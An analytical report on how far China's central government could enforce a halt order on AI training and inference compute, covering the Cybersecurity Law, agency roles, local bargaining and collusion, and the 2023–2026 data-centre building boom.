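# Limits on Beijing's practical control over domestic and offshore AI compute

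## What would a halt order have to reach?

A halt order is an instruction from a central government to stop some or all AI training or operation, whatever its legal form. A government might issue one after an accident with an AI system, or as its side of a bargain with a rival state. The order would have to reach compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, most of which is in specialised chips in data centres. In China the order would come from the central government in Beijing, which has closed whole industries before. Halting AI would be different because some Chinese developers use machines in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, and because nobody outside the government knows how complete Beijing's list of domestic machines is.

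### Compute and how analysts count it

The most important chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once, and training an AI model requires the same kind of work. The American company Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that developers use for training, and Huawei and other Chinese firms make competing chips. A server commonly holds eight GPUs, and a cluster joins hundreds or thousands of servers with fast cabling so that they work as one machine.

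Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, that would supply the same compute. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in training. Nvidia's older A100 performs about 312 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules on China, performs about 148 trillion and counts as 0.15. The conversion covers only arithmetic, so it understates the H20's usefulness for answering users, where the chip's fast memory matters a great deal.

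Chinese officials measure compute in EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second) rather than in H100e. In the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, six central bodies set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025. They wanted 35% of this, or about 105 EFLOPS, to be "intelligent compute", meaning capacity suited to AI. Converting these figures to H100e requires knowing which number format the officials assumed, because a chip's speed at 32 bits is a fraction of its speed at 16.

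The number of data centres is also a poor guide to what a halt order would have to reach. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that tenants filled 71.4% of China's data-centre racks at the end of June 2026, and cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that many older sites cannot physically take AI servers. Many data centres also run payments, hospital records and government websites, so an official who cut the power to a whole building to stop one AI job would stop those services too.

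What a halt order would have to reach depends as much on what it forbids as on where the chips are. Training a model takes weeks or months, during which software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on huge quantities of data. Training a leading model requires thousands of closely connected chips, so few sites can do it. Engineers save the state of a run at intervals, so if it stops suddenly, they lose only hours of work and can resume later.

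Running a finished model (inference) needs far fewer chips at a time than training one and can happen almost anywhere. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the parameters), so anyone with a copy and adequate hardware can run one. A ban could stop training of the largest models by reaching a small number of big clusters, but to stop all AI operation it would have to reach everyone with a suitable machine.

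### Who could give the order

The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the government but ranks below the Communist Party's leadership. The two sometimes issue policy together. The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) describes one example, the guidelines on advanced technology they issued on 9 October 2026. A nationwide halt would plausibly also be a joint order, with the ministries working out the details.

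Three central bodies would matter most:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planner. It follows investment in computing, and in 2026 it cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks from 2026 to 2030 while urging builders to match demand.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and industry. In June 2026 it set 17 tasks for joining AI with communications networks, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).
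- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, coordinates cybersecurity work and registers AI services. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe a new data security division there, beside its existing cybersecurity and enforcement divisions.

None of the three agencies is responsible for all of AI policy, and their relative influence has changed with the leadership's priorities. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the CAC came to dominate AI rules during the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology firms, and the NDRC gained influence once the leadership wanted growth again. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures indicates rank. The three can also act together. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in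 May 2026 they jointly issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Provincial, city and county governments would do much of the work of enforcing a halt order, and scholars have long disagreed about how far such governments bargain with Beijing over what they carry out. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen 2026) reports that some towns and counties are now winning data-centre investment from major cities, so the officials closest to the machines may have courted the owners, which could make them reluctant to enforce an order. But local officials can also guard central priorities closely. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet the leaders of DeepSeek, the province's best-known AI developer, and some of the company's staff have reportedly handed over their passports.

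### The emergency power in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law is the statute closest to the purpose of a halt order. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 renumbered its later articles, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. The emergency clause that older commentary cites as Article 58 is now Article 60.

Article 60 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET translation, 2026) allows authorities to adopt "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions, but only if the State Council decides on or approves them. Authorities may use these measures when national security and public order require it, or to deal with a major sudden incident.

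The clause is better suited to halting a chatbot service than a training run. Cutting a data centre off from the internet immediately stops remote users from reaching a chatbot hosted there, but a training run can continue without an outside connection if its data is already on site. Government lawyers could argue that the words "such as" leave room for stronger measures, and that a GPU cluster meets Article 76's definition of a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information under certain rules. The wording does not settle whether that argument would succeed, whether the State Council may name every province at once as a "specified region", or how long "temporary" lasts.

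The law's boundaries are clearer. Article 2 confines it to networks in mainland China, which, according to the translators' note, excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Article 77 lets the authorities freeze the assets of people abroad who endanger China's cybersecurity and cause severe consequences. That power is aimed at attackers and is poorly suited to someone who rents out servers. Article 79 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

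Other articles give the authorities weaker powers within China. Article 57 requires them to make operators remove the danger after a cybersecurity incident, and Article 58 lets provincial departments summon the head of a firm whose network poses a significant risk. But none of the law's penalty articles mentions Article 60, and the highest fine for neglecting security duties is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small compared with the price of a large cluster.

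Inside China these gaps probably matter little, because Beijing also governs through Party instructions, and even very senior officials are subject to Party discipline. In November 2026 the authorities put Shanghai's Party secretary, a Politburo member, under investigation, though they cited only suspected violations of discipline and law and named no company. The gaps matter more abroad, where a foreign company will ask which law obliges it to act.

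### No nationwide order on record

As far as public reporting through late November 2026 shows, Beijing has not ordered a nationwide stop to AI computing or announced a plan for one. Officials could have a secret contingency plan that would not appear in such reporting.

CAC-backed frameworks have included a scenario of AI escaping human control since 2024, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The May 2026 policy on agents requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Those duties apply to each developer's own products and do not create a central shutdown mechanism.

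The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns that AI's self-improvement might outrun human prediction and control. The framework is guidance, and the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick for regulators, not a compulsory law, in a state-television interview published in 陈 (2026), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*. Binding rules may follow. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, and the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called in September for the swift creation of a full AI risk control system, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

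China's public plans for compute all call for growth. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to building more of it. The October guidelines call for both emergency-response systems and more computing power. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, a China Daily editorial dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering". Beijing could still reverse these commitments in an emergency, but it would probably have to improvise much of the procedure.

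### Who holds the compute

Large internet firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are the easiest holders of compute to find. Regulators know their executives and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion during the tech crackdown. They have also placed state representatives on the boards of some technology companies. The central government has more direct control over China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, the telecom carriers, because it owns them and appoints their leaders.

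Data centres owned by local governments are accountable first to a city or province, and many need the income. A November 2026 commentary in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, said that some of these centres had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not meet the demands of large AI models, and that centres without customers would struggle to recover their costs. Such centres add less to the country's AI capacity than their floor space suggests. Their managers also have a financial reason to keep any customer they find.

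Universities and research institutes hold smaller clusters, which the 2023 action plan encouraged them to build as their projects required. Many private operators, most of them small, also have compute: firms that rent out servers, factories with computers on the production line, and companies from outside the industry. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, where a telecoms regulator would be unlikely to look first for a leading AI laboratory.

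Each machine abroad involves three parties: the operator that runs the data centre, the tenant whose work runs on the machine, and the host state whose law applies. Sometimes a Chinese company is both operator and tenant; the ministries behind the 2023 plan urged Chinese firms to build computing facilities overseas. In other cases a foreign landlord owns the data centre and its machines, and the Chinese developer only rents them.

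### Three conditions for success

To stop a given machine, Beijing must know where it is, have authority over someone who can stop it, and get that person to obey in time. That person need not be the owner, since a tenant can end a job, an operator can shut down the servers, and a grid company can cut the power.

Suppose a trading firm in a provincial city has bought 400 GPUs through resellers and keeps them in a rented room. Beijing bans training, MIIT passes the ban to the provinces, the provinces pass it to the data centres on their lists, and no official ever visits the firm. The ban still covers the firm, and fear of discovery may be enough to make it comply, but nobody can check. The firm's chips are unregistered, which is different from being smuggled, because Chinese officials may know about a chip that entered China in breach of US export controls. Central lists may have gaps. *China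 launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 MIIT told all regions to survey the AI service providers in their territory and open files on them. This is only indirect evidence of gaps, because the survey concerns companies that sell AI services, not owners of chips.

Beijing may know where a data centre is and still lack the authority to shut it down. Suppose a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary rents 5,000 GPUs from a Malaysian company. Beijing can order the parent firm to end the lease, and that may well work. But if the subsidiary's managers live abroad and refuse, the Malaysian company still has a paying customer and has no duty under Chinese law to switch anything off. Beijing is trying to extend its reach with draft export controls that would treat deploying one of China's most advanced models overseas as exporting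 technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Under the draft, licences could be automatic where the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure. The rule would give Beijing more control over the developer but not over the Malaysian company.

A halt order can fail because of delay, even if nobody openly defies it. For example, a developer's training run at a city-owned centre might have three weeks left on 10,000 H100e. City officials could acknowledge the order, ask whether it covers existing contracts, and wait for a reply. If the run continues and the reply takes three weeks, the developer will have used about 5 million more H100-hours and finished the model.

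Residual compute is the compute still running at a stated time after the order, and its size depends on how much the three failures overlap. If Beijing knows of 90% of the compute, has authority over 90%, and the holders of 90% comply in time, and if the failures are independent, the order stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The order stops 90% if the same tenth of the compute fails all three tests, and 70% if three separate tenths fail one test each. Some overlap is likely in practice, because an operator that has hidden its chips from the authorities is also unlikely to comply promptly.

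## Does "fragmented authoritarianism" still describe China?

"Fragmented authoritarianism" is the best-known account of how provincial, city and county officials treat central orders. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed that agencies and local governments below the top leadership bargain over Chinese policy and alter it as they carry it out. Brødsgaard explains that the name joins two seemingly contradictory forces, authoritarian rule and fragmentation. Scholars still use the thesis, but some now doubt it because Xi Jinping has concentrated so much power since 2012.

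### What the thesis claims

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) sets out the thesis at length and tests its limits. It argues that authority below the very top of the system is "fragmented and disjointed", partly because of how the state is built. *Beijing's behind the scenes reforms* (2018) describes two hierarchies, the Party and the state, that run through five levels of government: central, provincial, city, county and township. Each ministry has a vertical line of offices beneath it, which Chinese officials call a *tiao* (strip). Each local government is a *kuai* (block), with authority over the offices in its territory. Many local offices answer to both a strip and a block.

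Ministries and provinces have the same rank, so a minister cannot give orders to a provincial governor. The same problem recurs at lower levels. For decades a city's environmental bureau answered to both the provincial bureau and the city government, and the provincial bureau had no power over the city government. If the provincial bureau wanted to punish a polluting factory and the mayor wanted the factory's taxes, only the province's top leaders could settle the dispute.

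Officials supervise compute in a similar way. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) cites the 2024–2027 plan for computing infrastructure in the city of Beijing. The city's economy and information technology bureau issued the plan jointly with the Beijing Communications Administration, which belongs to MIIT's vertical line.

A halt order could become the subject of bargaining. If MIIT told a province to stop training at a city-owned data centre, the instruction would reach a city bureau whose budget and chief depend on the mayor. The mayor, whose city borrowed to build the centre, might ask for an exemption for contracts already signed. MIIT cannot dismiss the mayor, and it needs the city's staff to inspect other sites. It could appeal to the State Council, but the State Council cannot hear every such dispute during an emergency. The ministry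 might therefore let existing contracts run for another month, so training the order was meant to stop would continue even though nobody had rejected the order.

Lieberthal and Lampton define bargaining as negotiation over resources between units that can effectively veto each other. They name several changes in the 1980s that encouraged it. Local governments acquired "extrabudgetary" funds from outside the central budget, which let them pursue their own preferences with less regard for demands from above. Leaders also purged and demoted fewer people for backing a losing proposal, which made officials more willing to argue. A city that earns its own money from a data centre has some of the same independence today.

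The thesis never implied that Beijing was helpless. Most of the evidence came from economic agencies, because foreign scholars could get interviews there. Contributors to Lieberthal and Lampton's volume who studied personnel policy, education and the military found much less bargaining. Fragmentation was worst between the ministries and the provinces, while power was highly concentrated above the ministries and below the provinces. Bargaining was more likely when tangible resources were at stake, the two sides needed each other, and the rules were not fixed and clear.

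A halt order would affect expensive machines, and Beijing would need local inspectors. The clarity of the rules would depend on how they were drafted. The choice of agency would also matter. The NDRC and MIIT are economic agencies of the kind that scholars studied. If the leadership gave the job to the police or the Ministry of State Security, the evidence of bargaining would be a poor guide, because no contributor had enough access to the civilian security agencies to describe how they work.

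Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, revised the thesis to include newcomers to policy bargaining. He argued that the rules of bargaining still held, but that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials only loosely connected to a policy had learned to use them. He calls these newcomers policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, reputation or money in promoting a policy. His evidence came from three disputes over hydropower and from trade talks with the European Union over child-resistant lighters. In the dispute over Yangliuhu, a project that affected the 2,000-year-old Dujiangyan irrigation works, opponents switched from discussing the development of western China to discussing the protection of cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate reason to intervene.

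Opponents of a long halt could do something similar by describing it as a danger to hospitals or national defence, which would bring more ministries into the argument. But building such a coalition takes time. In the first days after an order, Beijing would have more to fear from officials who accepted it but quietly failed to carry it out.

### How officials avoid orders without refusing them

Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, asked how local officials distinguish the policies they must carry out from those they can ignore. Rural officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but neglected central rules against taking too much from villagers or coercing them. Superiors can count taxes, cremations and births more easily than the times an official refrained from coercing someone.

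O'Brien and Li call this selective implementation and trace it to how the Party manages its officials, and also to the end of mass campaigns. Each level of government manages the leaders one level down, so a township head has to please the county more than Beijing. Under the "cadre responsibility system", superiors set targets for officials and judge them by the results.

Local officials are more likely to carry out an order when it is tied to a key target. Lo and Tang explain in *Conclusion* that China centralises control of appointments but decentralises implementation. This pushed local leaders towards economic growth and away from environmental problems, which their superiors were less likely to make key targets. Beijing can redirect this system by changing the targets. Some already work as vetoes, so that missing one cancels an official's good results on the rest. If the leadership made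 "no unauthorised training" a veto target, ambitious officials would have a strong reason to enforce it.

Findings about targets are less certain to carry over to compute. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control*, a study of how the Party controls its local officials, drew on some 150 interviews, mainly in two townships in Jiangsu and Shandong. Township officials deal with matters that their superiors understand, but a county leader's superiors may not know what a GPU cluster is doing even when they visit it.

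Targets also depend on honest reporting. The sociologist Xueguang Zhou, in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (2010), studied how local governments form alliances to weaken the original intention of instructions from above. He calls this collusion, and it can include the officials who are supposed to do the checking. Officials at different levels work together to produce the achievements that higher authorities demand, or to cover up problems (Zhou 2022, *Collusion among Local Governments*). For example, if a city has told its province that every data centre has stopped, but one county's centre is still running, an inspection would embarrass both the city and the county. The city then has a reason to warn the county before the inspectors arrive.

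Zhou argues that the system keeps producing collusion because the people who make decisions are separate from those who carry them out, not because individuals are incompetent or dishonest. He also argues that centralised decision-making and stronger incentives have made it worse. An official who faces severe punishment for missing an unrealistic target has more to gain from hiding the failure. CLM's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020) describes a paradox in his work: the central government holds nearly all the power, yet local governments have enormous discretion in practice, and this combination helps a very large and varied country function.

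O'Brien (2010), replying to Zhou, goes further and questions whether collusion is really disobedience. He argues that the alliances are open and well established, that governance would cease without the flexibility they provide, and that scholars of weak implementation often take Beijing's words too seriously. If he is right, many officials who ignored past orders had correctly guessed that Beijing did not mean them literally. The record would then overstate how many would ignore an order that Beijing did mean, and Beijing would first have to convince officials, within hours, that it was serious.

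### Has Xi Jinping ended the fragmentation?

According to Lieberthal and Lampton, nothing in the constitution stopped the central leaders from redistributing authority radically, but doing so would take either a new strongman or firm agreement among all the top leaders. Otherwise, they thought, officials at every lower level were likely to sabotage national directives. Xi is plausibly such a strongman. Stronger central control since 2012 therefore fits the reasoning behind the thesis, even if it makes the bargaining of the 1980s a worse description of China today.

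*The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021), a paper for the Japan Forum on International Relations, examines the question through military-civil fusion, the policy of linking China's military and civilian industries. Under Deng Xiaoping, officials reformed one policy area at a time, by trial and error, and local governments had considerable autonomy. Under Xi's "top-level design", the Party centre coordinates reform across many areas at once. Lim reports that some scholars think this shows the limits of the fragmented authoritarianism model and that others want to replace the model altogether.

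One tool for central coordination is the leading small group, a committee, typically under a member of the top leadership, that brings rival agencies together. These groups predate Xi's rule and existed in the 1980s, when the authorities did not announce their membership. Grunberg, who studied China's energy administration, treats their growing importance as an institutional "fix" for fragmentation. In a halt, such a group could save time by giving the NDRC, MIIT and CAC a single instruction, but the provinces would still have to pass it on to the counties.

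Beijing has also shortened some chains of command below the provinces. During the 2016 to 2020 five-year plan, it began moving environmental bureaus under vertical management, which made them less dependent on the mayors whose factories they inspected. Beijing could not make a comparable change in the middle of a halt, so it would have to use the offices it already had.

Campaign-style enforcement, a quicker remedy, is a short, intense central drive that suspends ordinary bargaining to obtain compliance on one goal. The leadership announces a deadline, sends inspectors who do not depend on the local government, and publicly punishes a few officials to warn the others. Local leaders put other work aside because their careers depend on a single result. O'Brien and Li count the end of mass campaigns among the causes of selective implementation, which suggests that reviving campaigns should reduce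 it, at least for the order being enforced. Zhou's *The Logic of Governance in China* treats campaigns as a mechanism of governance and gives them a chapter alongside those on bargaining and collusion.

Campaigns are hard to sustain because the inspectors' and officials' other work piles up. When the inspectors leave, the local government has the same interests as before. A campaign would suit a halt of several weeks, giving Beijing time to find and disconnect machines. A halt of several years would need permanent inspectors or a physical change such as removing the chips.

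Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues most directly that Beijing's control over AI is now stronger than the thesis implies. In his hybrid model, local governments keep their freedom where growth and market incentives dominate, but the Party asserts vertical control over technologies it considers strategic, including semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. He attributes the change largely to US restrictions. Decentralised development worked while China could buy what it needed abroad, he argues, but once it could not, subsidies from local governments and industry were not enough. Bartley dates the move towards central coordination to 2022 and says it has left the provinces less room to promote their own policies.

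His evidence is suggestive but mixed. He places the change after 2022, but one of the documents he cites for it, MIIT's action plan for new data centres, is from July 2021. He also cites a July 2025 speech in which Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. The speech shows that Xi wanted more control, but also that local governments were still making investments he disliked three years after the supposed change.

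Bartley's example of chip production is less relevant to a halt. Beijing aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates put the figure at 30% in 2024. Making advanced chips requires skills and equipment that a government cannot create by order, while stopping a machine requires only that someone with access to it agrees to do so.

### What studies of AI policy add

Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, quote Roberts and co-authors (2023), who described China's approach to governing AI as fragmented authoritarianism. In their account, central agencies and local interests strike a balance that supports innovation, responds to and uses populism, and further strengthens central control, so the term does not imply a weak centre.

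Chen and Xu use Chinese laws, policy documents and company statements to examine the protection of minors and the regulation of online content. They find that the state, private firms and society produce the rules together. One case is the system, begun in 2005, for preventing online addiction among minors. This evidence explains well how China makes rules for digital services, but a firm can usually comply with such rules and stay in business, whereas a halt order would require it to stop some or all of its work.

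In *Techno-Federalism* (2025), Wu argues that the technology industry has become a third regulatory force in China and the United States, alongside central and local governments. He argues that companies advance their interests by exploiting local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions. On China, he discusses how private firms help automate the courts, how digital platforms act as local co-regulators, and how software, hardware and infrastructure are governed. He accepts that authority is still more centralised in China than in the United States.

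If Wu is right, a developer under a halt order might offer a sympathetic city new investment, for example, in return for a lenient inspection. It might also move its work to a province that interprets the order less strictly. An inspector who relies on the developer's engineers to explain what a cluster is doing would let the developer certify its own compliance.

Cheng and Lim add evidence from corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and studies of firms such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The state typically holds a minority stake in a private AI firm and influences its strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers run its daily operations. Local governments use subsidies, tax breaks and selective oversight to align firms with national goals. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of state influence. Private pressure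 from Party officials, for example, would probably not appear in them.

Local governments have used these incentives to persuade firms to do more of something that was already profitable. In a halt, they would have to use subsidies to compensate firms for lost business, or threaten them. Because officials have long used money to persuade AI firms, many have had little practice at threatening them, though this does not show that they would be bad at it.

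### When would local officials disobey?

A simple inequality combines these mechanisms. Let B be what a local official gains by leaving the machines on, such as revenue for the city. Let p be the probability that higher authorities find out, and S the harm the punishment would do to the official. An official who considers only self-interest will carry out the order if p × S is greater than B. If B is 5 and S is 50, the official obeys when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If a supervisor helps hide the machines and that chance falls from 20% to 5%, the official's best choice becomes disobeying.

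Real officials may also obey out of loyalty, habit or fear of the AI system that prompted the order. The inequality is still useful because it shows how the features of an order affect behaviour:

- **Vague wording** lowers S, because an official can claim to have misunderstood. In Lieberthal and Lampton's volume, Melanie Manion's study of rules on officials' retirement found that the bureaucrats responsible treated flexible and ambivalent policies as no policy at all.
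- **High cost to local revenue** raises B.
- **Difficulty of checking** lowers p, as O'Brien and Li's work implies, and makes it safer for supervisors to join in a cover-up.
- **Personal backing from the top leader** raises S for everyone involved, including those supervisors.
- **Long duration** raises B, because the losses grow each month. It also lowers p if the inspectors move on to something else. If inspections continued at the same rate, a long order would give Beijing more chances to catch evaders, so this prediction depends partly on attention fading.

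Different halt orders would score very differently on these counts. The table compares a narrow order with a broad one.

| Feature | One-month stop to the largest training runs | Indefinite stop to all AI operation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Specific, if Beijing names the sites and defines training | Vague at the edges, because much ordinary software contains AI |
| Duration | Brief | Lasting |
| Cost to local revenue | Moderate, and Beijing could compensate for it | High, and growing |
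| Checking | Feasible at known large clusters | Very hard, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copied model |
| Top leader's backing | Probably strong throughout | Probably strong at first, but harder to maintain as costs rise |

The narrow order has most of the features that favour obedience, but it would need careful wording. Developers run experiments and adjust models after the main training ends, and a firm could describe a forbidden run as one of these activities. Beijing would also have to say which existing policies the order suspended. In its current plans, it tells local governments to expand computing, and Lieberthal and Lampton found that lower-level officials tend to ignore or circumvent inconsistent decisions. A mayor given both instructions could follow the expansion plan because it funded the data centre.

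Local disobedience would matter least at the large internet firms and telecom carriers, which Beijing can deal with directly. It would matter more at city-owned centres, because the city government that loses money from the halt may also employ the inspectors. Small private operators probably have less influence over local officials, but Beijing would depend on those officials to find the operators.

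These predictions can be tested against Beijing's directives on data centres and chips, its ban on cryptocurrency mining and its factory closures, which differed in how precise, costly and easy to check they were. The predictions would be wrong if officials obeyed vague, lasting and expensive orders as faithfully as precise and short-lived ones, or if they often evaded orders that Xi personally backed and that inspectors could easily check. However, Beijing probably writes its clearest orders and sends the most inspectors when it cares most about the result, so good compliance in those cases may owe more to the leadership's determination than to the wording. The most informative cases are therefore those in which Beijing cared a great deal but could not easily check whether anyone had obeyed.

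## Have operators obeyed Beijing's orders on data centres and chips?

Since 2023 Beijing has tried to control where local governments build AI data centres, how heavily they are used, and which chips go into them. Local officials built far more than customers needed, but the largest internet firms appear to have stopped buying particular Nvidia chips when regulators told them to. None of these orders made anyone switch off a machine that was earning money, so they are only indirect evidence of how operators would respond to a halt order.

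### The building boom

The boom began in the spring of 2023, after the American company OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Chinese companies raced to stockpile AI chips. At its height, from late 2023 to early 2024, builders announced over 500 new data-centre projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Beijing had encouraged them through its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which aimed to turn western provinces into hubs for storing and processing data and which the NDRC estimated would cost up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). Huawei and the state carrier China Mobile joined the boom with local governments' support, followed by speculators. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* lists local governments, state-backed firms and real-estate speculators among the builders, and reports that over 150 of the centres were operating.

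Many of the new centres had few customers. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reports that Chinese media were describing excess capacity well before the boom ended. The best-known figure, that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, spread through Caiwei Chen's March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), Chen interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, but the 80% figure came from Chinese news outlets.

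The figure is weak evidence because "up to" makes it a maximum and its meaning changed as others repeated it. Chen's article applied it to newly built computing resources, while a later JPMorgan report applied it to all of China's data centres. ifeng's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an essay from the news site Guancha, objects that this lumps ordinary server halls and supercomputers together with AI centres.

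The essay also distinguishes five industry meanings of "utilisation": the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of equipment switched on, how heavily the chips are used, the share of a training run's time spent on useful calculation, and the share of capacity that earns money. One centre in western China, built for about 1,000 chips, had filled fewer than half its racks and was using less than 30% of its installed servers. A journalist could truthfully report its utilisation as almost 50% or less than 15%, depending on the definition.

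More careful estimates still show a lot of idle capacity. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites two. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, calculated that customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI computing on offer in China in 2025, or 36.8%. The research arm of Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at AI computing centres at about 30%.

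Even the academy's figure must have left out most of China's AI chips, probably including many that the large internet firms run for themselves. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, but Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s alone by April 2025, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The large internet firms report the opposite problem. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly a card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle.

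Selective implementation explains much of the overbuilding. A Huxiu commentary argues that local officials turned Beijing's hard-to-measure goal of self-reliance in computing into buildings, which they could measure easily. A city can report its investment, racks and theoretical computing speed, but the same report does not show whether anyone rents the machines. The commentary attributes the empty racks to officials carrying out Beijing's wishes too thoroughly. If that is right, the boom is poor evidence of defiance, though it does show that officials will pursue the figures they report to their superiors even when the result is useless.

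### Beijing's attempts to slow the building

Beijing began setting limits while the boom was still under way. Its July 2024 action plan for greener data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*) set a target of filling at least 60% of the country's data-centre racks by the end of 2025. Under the plan, cities whose established data centres were less than half full were "in principle" not to plan new large ones. In Chinese official documents, "in principle" usually leaves room for exceptions.

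A year later Xi Jinping himself criticised the provinces. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* quotes him naming AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, then asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" He also warned against officials who invest rashly and leave their posts before the debts come due. At a briefing the following month, an NDRC official, Zhang Kailin, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, according to Fortune. But the same briefing promoted a new plan to speed up AI development, so a provincial governor could reasonably have concluded that Beijing wanted better projects rather than fewer.

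The NDRC's review of the sector had more force. w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The NDRC intended to reject projects that lacked a contract with a buyer for their computing power or fell below a minimum rate of use. Around the same time, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered local authorities to survey computing sites. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) shows that the survey covered planned, unfinished and working sites.

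Reuters found 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and over 100 in the 18 months to the summer of 2025, but it is hard to attribute the increase to the review because most of those 18 months came before 20 March 2025. There were also many more projects to cancel, since state investment in computing centres had risen from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Local governments were worried about the returns on these projects, and many would probably have cancelled them without an order. In roughly the first seven months of 2025 the state invested another 12.4 billion yuan, half the previous year's total, most of it in Xinjiang in the far west.

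Construction continued in 2026. By June, China had over 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to National Data Administration figures cited by Huxiu. In July, developers began work on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre at Qingyang, in Gansu province, and a company owned by the city of Jinan was planning a network to the standard of a 100,000-chip cluster. Neither project clearly breaks the 2025 ban, because neither is small. The ban may even have encouraged cities to propose larger centres. Chen reports that investment has also reached towns and counties, but a county that attracts a private company's data centre may not be taking part in the project itself.

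Beijing has had more success in steering where data centres are built. In November 2025, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that new large facilities must in principle go into the national hub clusters (Wang 2025, *新能源高质量消纳“施工图”出炉*). By September 2026, more than half of China's data-centre projects were in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research cited in Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reports that large projects now need central approval before construction starts.

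Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that takes part in the western programme, is the clearest example of compliance. Companies are building or planning 89 data centres there, according to Olcott and Wu in *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*. Power there costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against about 0.80 in Beijing, so companies had a strong financial reason to go where the government wanted them. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of loyalty.

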